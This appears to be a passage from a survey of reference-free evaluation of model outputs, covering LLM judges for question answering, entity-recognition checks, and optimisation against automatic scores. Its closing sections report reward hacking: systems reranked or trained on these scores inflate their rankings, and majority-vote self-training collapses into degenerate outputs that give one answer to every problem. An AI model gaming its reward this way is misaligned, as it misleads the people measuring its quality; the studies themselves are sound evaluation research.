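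Feng and colleagues tested FactForm on five older systems' answers to trivia and search-engine questions. Annotators looked up the facts for 400 answers and could label 384 of them correct or incorrect. The other graders in the table had access only to the references. A perfect grader would have 0 in both error columns.

| Grader | Average score for wrong answers | Average shortfall from 1 for right answers | AUC |
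|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.584 |
| LLM judge, yes or no | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.894 |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.930 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.985 |

FactForm accepted many more correct answers, though it also accepted wrong ones more often than the yes-or-no judge. The comparison partly reflects different criteria, because the annotators judged factual correctness and the other graders judged agreement with the references. FactForm also uses references whenever they match, so these results don't show how well a search-based judge would do without references.

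Search works best for facts that reliable pages state plainly. It cannot help much with questions about a company's internal records. A judge that finds the wrong page may also reject a correct answer.

### A small judge with a correlation of 0.83

One result seems to show that question answering is easy to score without references, and easier than summarization. In *PoQ-Judge*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to score outputs from only the query and the output. The largest model's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.830 with the quality measure on 150 answers to questions, but only 0.199 on 150 summaries.

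The small judges trained first on 45,000 responses that GPT-4 had scored, then on 1,400 answers and summaries that GPT-4o-mini had scored without references. They therefore learned to predict GPT-4o-mini's scores. If GPT-4o-mini gave a high score to the false answer that Curie won the chemistry prize in 1903, the judges would learn to prefer that answer.

The quality measure in the test was different. It was *token F1*, which combines the share of the output's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. If the reference is "1911", these answers score as follows:

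| Answer | Share of its words in the reference | Share of the reference covered | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1911" | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1.00 |
| "In 1911" | 1/2 | 1/1 | 0.67 |
| "Marie Curie won her chemistry prize in 1911" | 1/8 | 1/1 | 0.22 |
| "1903" | 0/1 | 0/1 | 0 |

Three of these answers are correct, but their scores range from 0.22 to 1.00. The measure strongly favours short answers, so a judge could partly predict the scores from length and form without knowing any facts.

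Two other results suggest that this happened to some extent. The smallest judge was a simple network with about 10 million parameters that detects sequences of two to five tokens. It was trained only on these texts, so it can't have stored many facts about the world, yet its correlation on question answering was 0.545. A separate score for relevance to the query had a correlation of −0.364 over both tasks, as one would expect if outputs that repeated the question lost points for their extra words. Tian and colleagues do not test this explanation, for example by comparing right and wrong answers of equal length.

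The largest judge did much better than the smallest, so it may also have learned something about correctness. But the conditions were favourable, because the questions came from SQuAD, which is based on Wikipedia, and the answers came from models with only 1.1 to 3.8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini probably knew many facts that these models got wrong, so the result is compatible with Krumdick and colleagues' finding that judges do better on questions they can answer. SQuAD questions also come with a passage, and Tian and colleagues do not say whether their judges saw it. If they did, their task was much easier.

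The low correlation for summaries is just as hard to interpret because, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge, good summaries can share few words with the reference. A judge could therefore assess summaries well and still correlate weakly with token F1. PoQ-Judge may be useful for ranking weak models on familiar questions, but the two correlations do not show that answers are easier to score than summaries.

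### Incomplete references and judges that ignore them

References can also cause errors in question answering. Feng and colleagues had people label 141 answers to questions from three standard datasets. Exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The rejected correct answers included paraphrases, answers absent from the reference list and answers whose reference was partly wrong. Accepting any answer that contained a reference reduced these errors to 19 but let through two wrong answers.

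Giving the references to an LLM judge doesn't fully solve this. In another sample, 26 factually correct answers were labeled "incorrect" because of the references. LLM judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them averages between 0.65 and 0.78.

Such errors can lead a team to choose the wrong confidence score. Feng and colleagues compared a model's stated confidence with adjusted versions using the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the confidence and the label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). Lower is better. For one correct answer, the stated confidence was 1.00 and the adjusted confidence was 0.72:

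| Label | Squared error of stated confidence | Squared error of adjusted confidence | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (the human label) | 0 | 0.08 | Stated |
| Incorrect (exact match) | 1 | 0.52 | Adjusted |

When exact matching rejects a correct answer, the error favours whichever method gave that answer less confidence. Suppose methods a and b give an answer confidences pₐ and p_b, and let e be the grading error, defined as the assigned label minus the true label. This error changes a's squared error minus b's by −2(pₐ − p_b)e. In the example, with a as the adjusted method, the change is −2 × (0.72 − 1.00) × (−1) = −0.56, which favours the adjusted method.

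Over all 141 answers, the methods chosen with exact-match labels appeared to improve the Brier score by 0.239, but under human labels they made it 0.103 worse. With a cut-off of 0.8, they accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 answers and rejected only 8 more wrong ones. A repeat with new questions found a loss of 0.017, which was not statistically significant. The formula determines the direction of the effect, but its size depends on the data.

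A judge may also ignore a reference that contradicts its memory. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with other answers of the same type, such as one person's name with another's. Judges then graded two answers to each question against the new reference. The answer that agreed with the new reference should have passed, and the one that agreed with the original should have failed. The table shows the judges' percent accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, and FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time.

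| Judge | SciQ, original reference | SciQ, replaced reference | FreshQA, original reference | FreshQA, replaced reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 96.5 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 98.1 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 97.1 | 64.3 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 97.6 | 95.1 |

A judge that ignored the new reference would score 0%, because it would pass the original answer and fail the new one. A judge that rejected both answers would score 50%. GPT-4o scored close to 50% on SciQ (49.8%), and the largest losses were on answers that matched the new reference. When the new reference matched a judge's own wrong answer, accuracy barely dropped.

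Random replacements can be absurd, such as naming someone who is not a footballer as the best goalkeeper. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell less, to 77.1%. Lee and colleagues call the problem a fundamental limitation because larger models and better prompts didn't reliably fix it. That conclusion is too strong given GPT-5's results, but the problem remains serious for anyone using an older or cheaper judge. After an election, for example, such a judge might reject the new president's name even though the reference contains it.

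A judge is sometimes right to ignore the reference. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 instead of 3 because of a missing minus sign. They also saw judges correctly overrule references to which people had deliberately added errors. A judge that always follows the reference will repeat such mistakes, but if it relies on its memory instead, it will reject new facts, so cases where the reference and the judge's memory disagree are good ones for a person to check.

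## Why named entity recognition resists reference-free scoring

A named entity recognition program, or *tagger*, reads a text and returns a list of *spans* (runs of consecutive words), each with a type. CoNLL's *Language-Independent Named Entity Recognition (II)*, the web page for a 2003 competition whose data researchers still use, gives the example "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad". The correct output labels U.N. as an organisation, Ekeus as a person and Baghdad as a location.

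NER output is harder to check than a summary, even though in both cases the checker has the source text and rarely has to look anything up, as it would for a factual question. Many NER errors are omissions, and a checker can find those only by searching the text for entities, which is the task the tagger has just done.

### Precision, recall and F1

Under strict scoring, a span is correct only if its first word, last word and type all match the reference. A *spurious* entity is one the tagger returned that is not in the reference, and a *missed* entity is one in the reference that the tagger did not return.

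precision = correct / (correct + spurious)

recall = correct / (correct + missed)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The sentence "Jordan Hughes joined Bank of England in Leeds after leaving Reuters" has four entities: a person (Jordan Hughes), two organisations (Bank of England and Reuters) and a location (Leeds). System A returns only Jordan Hughes and Leeds. System B finds all four entities but splits Bank of England into "Bank" and "England".

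| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 3 |
| Spurious | 0 | 2 |
| Missed | 2 | 1 |
| Precision | 2/2 = 1.0 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Recall | 2/4 = 0.5 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Systems A and B have the same F1, but someone who checks the returned labels one by one will accept both of A's, reject two of B's, and conclude that A is better. A system that returned only Leeds would also look perfect, despite a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4.

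Precision depends only on the returned spans, so a checker can estimate it from a sample of them. Recall also depends on how many entities the tagger missed, and those could be anywhere in the text. A text of n words has n(n + 1)/2 possible spans, which is 66 for an 11-word sentence and over 200,000 for a 650-word article.

Even with a reference, the result depends on how strictly the scorer matches spans. *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025), which tests extraction tools on US aviation data, uses four matching rules that differ in whether the boundaries must match exactly and whether the type must be right. Under the loosest rule, any overlap with a reference entity counts as correct. "Bank" and "England" both qualify, so B's F1 rises to 1.0 while A's stays at 0.67.

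### Correct labels depend on a guideline

The CoNLL-2003 dataset includes the sentence "EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb". The reference labels "EU" as an organisation and both "German" and "British" as miscellaneous, one of CoNLL's four types. OntoNotes, another standard dataset, has 18 types, according to the *Dataset Card for "tner/ontonotes5"* on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face. These include NORP, which covers nationalities and religious or political groups. Brunstein (2002) explains the distinction behind NORP in *Annotation Guidelines for Answer Types*, where "American" is a nationality and "America" is a geopolitical entity.

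A company that wants only people, organisations and places would leave both nationality words unlabelled. A tagger that labels only EU therefore misses two entities under CoNLL's guideline but none under the company's. The two-worlds argument applies here too, except that the guidelines differ rather than the facts.

Datasets also differ in where entities begin and end. In *ToMMeR*, Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025) built a small model that uses a language model's internal activations to mark every span that looks like an entity. It found 98.6% of the entities in the MultiNERD dataset but only 42.0% of those in ACE 2005. ACE annotators mark "the president" where ToMMeR marks "president", and they also mark pronouns.

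Giving a checker the guideline along with the text removes some of this ambiguity, but even people find guidelines hard to follow. In *Named Entity Recognition without Labelled Data*, Lison, Hubin and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers label financial news with nine entity types, after a qualifying test. Cohen's kappa between two workers was only 0.39, and the labels for quantities were so inconsistent that the researchers dropped that type.

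Coherence and diversity scores do not suit a list of labels. Similarity to the prompt does not work either, because taggers copy their spans from the input. A tagger that returned the whole sentence as one organisation would have a cosine similarity of 1 with the input.

### What a checker can find

Without reference labels, many people read through some of the output. Pelagios' *Evaluation for named entity recognition (NER) and entity linking (EL)*, a practical guide for people who work with historical texts, calls this "eye-balling". Reading only the labels would catch B's errors but miss A's. More systematic checks also differ in which errors they can find.

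| Check | Spurious entities | Missed entities |
|---|---|---|
| Format rules | Only invented text | Only when the output breaks off |
| Dictionary of known names | Some | Only names in the dictionary |
| Confidence of each span | Many | No, except for near misses |
| Agreement among taggers | If the taggers make different errors | If another tagger found them |
| Merged labelling rules | If the rules make different errors | If at least one rule found them |
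| LLM judge that sees one span at a time | Many | No |
| LLM judge that sees the whole labelled text | Many | Those the judge notices |
| Model trained on reference labels | Overall estimate only | Overall estimate only |

### Format and dictionary checks

Language models usually return entities as structured text, such as a JSON list, and a program can tell whether the list is complete. *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (Chaganti, 2026) compared nine taggers small enough to run on a laptop. On articles of about 4,000 characters, 27% of the lists from the smallest language model, Qwen3-0.6B, were incomplete. More than tripling the output limit reduced this only to 25%. A version with 4 billion parameters had no such failures.

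Checking for broken lists catches output that is always bad, but it misses complete lists that can still be bad. The older tagger spaCy always returned valid output, yet its F1 on the same articles was 0.385.

A program can also check that every returned name occurs in the text, which catches names that the model made up. *FINERWEB* (Golde, Haller and Akbik, 2025) used this check to build a dataset in 91 languages from labels by GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 27B, and also required the names to be listed in the order they appear in the text. Only 77.4% of Gemma's labels passed. Some of the rest may have been right, because a correct name listed out of order fails the second test. The filter can therefore turn correct labels into missed entities.

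With a dictionary of known names, a program can check more than the format. If the dictionary lists Leeds as a city, the program can flag any text in which "Leeds" has no label or has the label "person". The baseline in the CoNLL competition used such a list, labelling only names that had a single type in the training data. It had a precision of 71.9% and a recall of 50.9% on English news, compared with 31.9% and 28.9% in German.

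A list built from similar articles therefore could not cover about half of the English entities. Larger lists help, but *Empirical Analysis of Unlabeled Entity Problem in Named Entity Recognition* (Li, Liu and Shi, 2020) describes the same pattern of high precision and low recall in earlier work by Yang and colleagues. Their dictionary of 71,664 names gave an F1 of only 48% on Chinese news.

Comparing a tagger's labels for the same name within a document requires no dictionary. Lison and colleagues point out that "Komatsu" can be a Japanese town or a manufacturer, but one article is rarely about both. If a tagger labels Komatsu as a company in four places and skips it in a fifth, the fifth is probably a missed entity. This check cannot detect the error if the tagger skips all five mentions.

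### Confidence of each span

Some taggers give a confidence score with each span. Chaganti tested three sizes of GLiNER, a compact model built for NER, on news sentences, social media posts and long articles. The scores separated correct from incorrect spans with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. However, they greatly overestimated accuracy, with an expected calibration error between 0.24 and 0.47. Temperature scaling cut this error by roughly 40% to 65%.

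Dropping the spans with the lowest confidence therefore raises precision. Chaganti chose the confidence cut-off on one part of the labelled data and tested it on another. F1 rose by 0.01 to 0.06 in most cases, but for the medium-sized GLiNER it rose by 0.13 on social media posts and 0.14 on the long articles, probably because that model returned many doubtful spans.

A tagger returns no confidence score for the entities it misses. If system A gives Jordan Hughes a confidence of 0.96 and Leeds 0.94, its mean confidence is 0.95, even though it missed half of the entities. GLiNER does compute scores for the spans it rejects, so a reviewer could look at those just below the cut-off. This would recover near misses but not names that the model scored close to zero.

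Mean confidence is therefore a weak guide to F1 on a particular text. For the smallest GLiNER model, the Spearman correlation between the two was 0.30 on the news sentences and 0.46 on the social media posts. Confidence was also no lower on texts with many names that were absent from the dataset's training split. A team that moves its tagger to a new subject can't count on confidence to fall when the tagger performs worse.

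### Agreement among taggers

A second tagger can find entities that the first one missed. Systems A and B both tag Jordan Hughes and Leeds, and B also tags Reuters, "Bank" and "England". With B's output as the reference, A has a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.57. Reversing the roles swaps precision and recall and leaves F1 unchanged. A did miss Reuters, but "Bank" and "England" are B's errors, and the scores don't separate the correct addition from the wrong ones.

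Two models can have low agreement even when few of their labels are wrong. In the dataset by Golde and colleagues, only 31.5% of the labels from GPT-4o mini and Gemma matched exactly. Neither model had a fixed list of types, and the merged dataset contained about 235,000 types. If one model wrote "person" and the other "human", the labels did not match, although both were right. A shared list of types would make such a comparison more informative.

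Chaganti tested more directly how well agreement can replace reference labels. Three large language models from different companies labelled 93 articles, and the labels that at least two of them gave formed a makeshift reference. People then corrected this reference, deleting only 22 of its 1,639 entities but adding 143. The makeshift reference therefore had a precision of 0.987 and a recall of 0.919.

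These figures overstate the panel's accuracy, as Chaganti acknowledges, because people who edit existing labels tend to leave them unchanged. On two standard datasets labeled by people who had not seen the panel's output, its F1 was 0.834 and 0.749, compared with 0.952 on the articles. Differences in labeling guidelines, rather than errors, may explain part of that gap.

Even a few gaps in a reference can distort a comparison. Suppose the makeshift reference for the sentence about Jordan Hughes lacks Reuters. A tagger that finds all four entities then gets a precision of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86, while one that also misses Reuters gets a perfect score. Taggers that resemble the panel are the most likely to share its gaps. In Chaganti's test, all five language models scored higher against the panel's labels than against the corrected ones, and all three GLiNER models scored lower. These are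 the F1 scores of the strongest systems:

| Tagger | Against the panel's labels | Against the corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (language model) | 0.713 | 0.684 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (language model) | 0.608 | 0.578 |
| GLiNER large | 0.582 | 0.619 |

Correcting the labels moved GLiNER ahead of DeepSeek. Another table in the paper lists GLiNER at 0.603 against the corrected labels, which still places it second but makes the shift smaller. The two systems' confidence intervals overlap, so it is not certain which is better. The direction of the bias is more convincing than the new ranking, because it is the same for every system of each kind and because the correctors started from the panel's labels, which would tend to hide the bias.

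Running one tagger several times can substitute for a panel and uses fewer resources. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2024) note in *ReverseNER* that voting over repeated runs can remove invented entities but not errors from misunderstanding the context, since the model makes those every time.

### Merging noisy labelling rules

Agreement between sources is a better guide if the more reliable sources count for more. Lison and colleagues wrote 52 *labelling functions*, each of which labels some kinds of entity. Some are taggers trained on other data, some look up names in lists such as Wikipedia's, and others follow hand-written rules about capital letters or dates. A *hidden Markov model* merges their labels. It treats each word's true label as unknown and estimates from unlabelled text how often each function assigns each label when the true label is, say, "person".

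The core of the calculation is simple. In "Jordan signed with Paris in June", suppose that "Jordan" is equally likely to be a person or a location before any function has run. Three functions then report a label, with these invented reliabilities:

| Function and its report | Probability of this report for a person | Probability of this report for a location |
|---|---|---|
| News tagger: "person" | 0.9 | 0.2 |
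| List of countries: "location" | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| List of first names: "person" | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Multiplying down the columns gives 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.144 for a person and 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.054 for a location. The probability that Jordan is a person is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.054) = 73%. The full model also uses the labels of neighbouring words, since some labels follow one another much more often than others do.

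Without correct labels, the program has to learn each function's reliability and the labels together. It starts with rough guesses of the reliabilities, uses them to estimate the labels, uses those labels to improve the guesses, and repeats until the estimates barely change. A tagger trained on the merged labels had an F1 about 7 points higher than one trained on text from another domain.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the functions make independent errors. That is doubtful for Lison and colleagues' four trained taggers, which share an architecture and word vectors.

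Missed entities are a harder limit. To speed up training, the model can give a word a label only if at least one function proposed it. If all 52 functions miss a new company, it will also be missing from the merged labels, and a tagger that finds it will appear to be wrong.

Missing labels also harm taggers trained on them. Li and colleagues deleted entity labels at random from the CoNLL training data and trained a standard tagger with the remaining labels. Its F1 was 90.7% with 10% of the labels missing, 79.0% with half missing, and 63.8% with 60% missing. Most of the loss came from teaching the tagger that the unlabelled names were not entities. When training used only a small random sample of the unlabelled spans as negative examples, F1 with 60% of the labels missing was 87.7%.

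### LLM judges of extracted entities

The simplest way to use an LLM judge is to show it one returned span at a time. Morand and colleagues did this because ToMMeR marks many spans that the standard datasets leave unlabelled. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each of 10,000 of these spans was an entity by Wikipedia's definition. On MultiNERD, ToMMeR's precision was 22% against the dataset's labels and 93% according to the judge. On GENIA, a biomedical dataset, the figures were 25% and 92%.

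The two figures differ because they rest on different guidelines, and neither is wrong. Wikipedia's definition of a named entity is much broader than a short list of types, so the judge accepts entities that a MultiNERD user would not want.

People agreed with the judge on 91.5% of the MultiNERD spans they checked, but kappa was only 0.45. Together, these figures imply that they would have agreed about 85% of the time by chance, because both accepted nearly every span. On GENIA, they agreed on 78.5%, with a kappa of 0.24. The judge may therefore give a fair estimate of overall precision while being much less reliable about which spans are wrong. It is also never shown the entities that ToMMeR missed.

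A judge that receives the whole text with its labels can look for missing labels as well as wrong ones. Plum, Bernardy and Ranasinghe (2026), in *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?*, tested this on Luxembourgish, which has few labelled texts. They labelled about 75,000 Wikipedia sentences automatically, mainly by following links to a database that records whether something is a person, a place or an organisation. LLM judges, prompted to check that each label was right and that none was missing, then decided which sentences to keep.

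Two native speakers did the same for 500 sentences and settled disagreements by discussion. They approved only 182, so a judge that discarded every sentence would have matched their decisions on the other 318.

| Judge | Verdicts that match the people's, out of 500 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini (identical results) | 405 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 367 | 0.47 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 362 | 0.45 |
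| Discarding every sentence | 318 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 236 | −0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 177 | −0.29 |
| The two people, compared with each other | 414 | 0.66 |

GPT-5 came close to the agreement between the two people, and the mini version could judge all the sentences for about $25. GPT-5 seems to have been better at judging labels than producing them. When Plum and colleagues asked it to label sentences itself, it marked no entities, though they did not try to find a prompt that worked.

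The errors were concentrated in certain kinds of sentences. GPT-5 rejected every sentence with a "miscellaneous" label that the people had approved, perhaps because the prompt defined that type only as any other named entity. GPT-OSS discarded 52 of 71 good sentences that mentioned a person. Gemma discarded all 60 sentences that correctly had no labels, apparently because it treated the absence of entities as a mistake. Such a filter skews which kinds of sentences remain in a dataset, and the average agreement doesn't measure this skew. The verdicts also apply to whole sentences, so they don't show whether a rejected sentence had a wrong label or a missing one.

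Golde and colleagues had Qwen3 235B rate the correctness and completeness of the labels in 25 passages for each of the 91 languages, and list the errors. The average ratings were 3.99 for correctness and 4.05 for completeness, out of 5. The model marked 3,961 of the 66,329 labels as wrong and listed 4,062 entities that had no label. If these counts are accurate, precision and recall are both about 94%.

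The recall figure is probably too high, because it counts only the omissions the judge noticed. In Chaganti's study, a panel of three models missed at least 8% of the entities, and a single judge has no obvious advantage over a panel. Newer models will notice more, but what counts as an omission still depends on the guideline, and this dataset had no fixed list of types.

It is also safer to have the judge give a verdict on each item and let a program add them up. *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction* (2025) covers a related task, finding which drugs cause which side effects in a text. In one of its examples, GPT-4o mini had to count the extracted items itself and seems to have treated four side effects as one.

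### Training a model to predict the score

The remaining approach is to learn to recognize bad output from examples with known scores. Nguyen, Jatowt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reference-free Evaluation at Inference for NER/NEL over OCRed Historical Texts* for text that optical character recognition (OCR) had extracted from scans of old documents. They also covered entity linking, which connects each name to an entry in a database.

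Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned language models on HIPE-2020, a collection of historical newspaper texts in English, French and German with entities marked by people. They used these reference labels to measure the true quality of each output in the training data, and trained the models to predict it. The trained models can then estimate the quality of new output without a reference. They conclude that the estimates are reliable in all three languages and good enough to support quality control.

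This method has an advantage over the others with missed entities. The scores it learns from can already reflect omissions, so it may learn to recognise signs of them, such as system A's two labels for a sentence with four capitalised names. The training data also contain examples of the guideline being applied, which may teach the method more than a description in a prompt would.

An estimator can predict NER quality well without examining the labels. Scanning errors make NER much harder. *In depth analysis of the impact of OCR errors* cites earlier work in which the performance of taggers fell from 90% to 60% when more than 20% of the characters were wrong. A model that only measured how garbled each page was would therefore correlate fairly well with true quality. Its scores would be enough to decide which pages need a human reader, but they would not help anyone choose between two taggers,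 because both would get the same score on every page. To test whether an estimator can distinguish between taggers, researchers need to compare its scores for different outputs on the same text.

The method needs no reference labels when in use, but it does need them for training. A team with a different guideline or different documents would need new labels, at least to check that the estimates still hold. A model trained on nineteenth-century newspapers would therefore save little labelling work for a modern company with no labelled text of its own.

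## What happens when systems are optimised for a reference-free score

Anyone who can score outputs without references can also use the score to choose among several outputs or to train a model. The score will then rise, but quality may not, because both methods also favour outputs that the score overrates.

### Searching for the highest-scoring output

A system can compute a reference-free score M(x, y) while in use and look for the output that maximises it:

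g(x) = the output y with the highest M(x, y)

Deutsch and colleagues conclude that every reference-free score is in effect a text generator, because a system can search for the output that the score rates highest. If researchers ranked translation systems by that score alone, they would know the winner in advance, because no system could beat this generator. Reference-based scores don't have this problem, since no system has the reference when it translates a new sentence.

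Deutsch and colleagues searched for high-scoring outputs in three ways, one for each score they studied:

- **Beam search.** Prism-src scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model. Beam search extends the few most probable partial translations word by word, which leads to an output close to the maximum.
- **Greedy extraction.** For QuestEval, a program builds a summary from the article's own sentences, each time adding the one that raises the score most.
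- **Reranking.** For COMET-QE, a translation model writes several candidates and a program keeps the one with the highest score.

In every language pair and on both summarisation datasets, the searches scored higher than all existing systems. On German to English, reranking reached a COMET-QE score of 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best system in the 2019 WMT contest. But the same outputs were often average or worse on reference-based scores. On one dataset, the summaries optimised for QuestEval were among the worst by ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs.

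One German sentence in the study describes a man who isn't ill but has "einen mächtigen Kater". *Kater* means both "hangover" and "tomcat". Beam search produced "he has only one powerful cat", which got a Prism-src score of −0.4. The human translation, "he only has quite a hangover", got a worse score, −1.6 (closer to zero is better). The literal translation is more predictable, so it does better on a score based on probability.

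### Which parts of the argument are proved

If some output has the highest score, no system can score higher. This doesn't guarantee that anyone can find that output, or that the output is good. However, if the score M(x, y) comes from a program that checks whether a list of prime factors is right, the output that maximises it is the correct answer. Optimisation does harm only where the score and the quality differ, and measuring how much they differ takes experiments.

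Deutsch and colleagues measured the quality of the optimised outputs with reference-based scores because new human ratings would have cost too much. They acknowledge this as a weakness of the experiments, since reference-based scores can penalise good alternatives.

They also compared the scores of human references and machine outputs. On German to English, only one system had a lower Prism-src score than the human translations. Nearly all the summarisation systems scored higher than the human summaries on QuestEval. COMET-QE showed less of this bias, probably because it was trained on human ratings, including some of human translations. Prism-src and the part of QuestEval that weights questions were trained on the same kind of data as the systems they score, so they may give high scores to outputs typical of those systems. COMET-QE was still not safe to optimise, because the reranked outputs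 scored far above the references.

Deutsch and colleagues tested whether each score favours systems that resemble its own best output. They treated that output as a reference and measured how closely other systems' outputs matched it. The average correlation between this similarity and the original score was 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval. These correlations are only limited evidence of bias, because good systems tend to resemble one another and even an unbiased score could produce high correlations. Agrawal and colleagues had earlier found no sign that similarity to Prism-src's own translations distorted its ranking of systems. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias can exist without having visibly changed those rankings.

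A newer result leaves the same question open. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an LLM judge that ranks translations without references. Machine translations corrected by people had an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The judge may rank text higher for being polished, or lower for the freer choices people make when they translate from scratch. The paper says only human ratings can settle this.

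Human translations are also no longer certain to be the best. When people rated translations for WMT's 2025 contest, the human references were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. A score that ranks a reference below machine output may therefore be right.

### Automatic and human rankings at WMT25

The 2025 contest had too many entries for people to judge them all, so the organisers first ranked the systems with AutoRank, a combination of automatic scores. For most language pairs, it averaged three reference-free scores (CometKiwi and two LLM judges) and two trained scores that use references (MetricX and XCOMET). In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that this ranking might favour systems that rerank their own outputs with such scores. Some participants had used GEMBA, the method behind both LLM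 judges, as a reward in training.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) later reported the human ratings. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first by AutoRank in all but one language pair, but the best system overall by human ratings was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs. The table shows five of these pairs. The best possible AutoRank is 1, and the human ratings run from 0 to 100.

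| English into | AutoRank, Shy-hunyuan-MT | AutoRank, Gemini | Human rating, Shy-hunyuan-MT | Human rating, Gemini | Human rating, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | 4.0 | 88.2 | 83.8 | 82.1 |
| Czech | 1.0 | 3.4 | 87.1 | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 2.5 | 79.9 | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 1.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 60.6 | 78.5 |

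The organisers suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT owed its automatic ranking to its training, which used XCOMET and GEMBA as rewards. Nobody tested a version trained without those rewards, so this is only a likely explanation. AutoRank mostly overrated the system, but the training clearly didn't ruin it. It has only 7 billion parameters, and in ten language pairs people rated it best among the small systems built from public data and models.

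Egyptian Arabic is the exception. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the four systems with the best AutoRank all had human ratings below 4. GPT-4.1 had a worse AutoRank, 6.7, but a human rating of 77.0.

This failure also affects scores that use a reference. CometKiwi, which uses no reference, rated Shy-hunyuan-MT above GPT-4.1, but so did MetricX and XCOMET, which had one. Both LLM judges rated GPT-4.1 higher. Their prompt named the target language, which probably helped. One of the judges was GPT-4.1 itself, but the other, Command A, gave the same ranking.

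### Training a model on its own majority vote

Training can exploit a score's errors further than reranking can, because it changes which outputs the model produces. In *reinforcement learning*, a model answers questions, a program gives each answer a reward, and an update makes the rewarded answers more likely. For maths problems, the reward is usually 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Several research groups have tried rewarding agreement or confidence instead, which doesn't require known correct answers.

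Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, repeat four steps:

1. Take 16 maths problems and have the model write 32 solutions to each.
2. Find the most common final answer to each problem.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every solution that ends with that answer, and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the model, then use the updated model for the next batch.

Training on a reference-free score works well at first. On two of three training sets, it matched the best results of training with correct answers, and at its peak it roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on new problems. On the third, a set of 17,398 competition problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while training with correct answers kept improving accuracy slowly.

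After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximises the reward, since 32 identical answers always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from another model, one problem about how much sugar to dissolve in water and one about the top speed of a wheel. The model solved both correctly in its reasoning, then answered 0 to each and received the full reward.

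### Why accuracy rises and then falls

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the rise. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer to a problem, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training on one vote ran until it could improve no further, the new probability would be

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / [p × e^(1/β) + (1 − p)]

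With β = 1, a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64 after one round, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three. Real updates raise it by less. If the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more probable, p approaches 1, whether that answer is right or wrong.

Training a model to give its own most common answer can raise its accuracy a good deal. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on each of seven problems, and 20% of the time on each of three others, where a wrong answer is the most common. Its accuracy is (7 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2) / 10 = 48%. Once it always gives its most common answer, it gets the seven right and the three wrong, so its accuracy is 70%.

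In this example, accuracy would then stay at 70%, so the formula doesn't explain why a language model ends up giving one answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies many problems trained together. In its model, a small shift shared by all the problems can reinforce itself and grow, even though the problems have different answers. But becoming surer of the answer to one problem can protect against this by making the language model surer of its different answers to others. Training can wear this protection away.

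The experiments by He and colleagues also suggest that problems affect one another. Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 updates, but training on 512 or more collapsed. The small sets changed the model less. Training on even 32 problems chosen so that the majority answer was almost always wrong improved the model's results on other problems, so the gain can't have come from learning the right answers to those 32. He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes early gains to learning the expected answer format.

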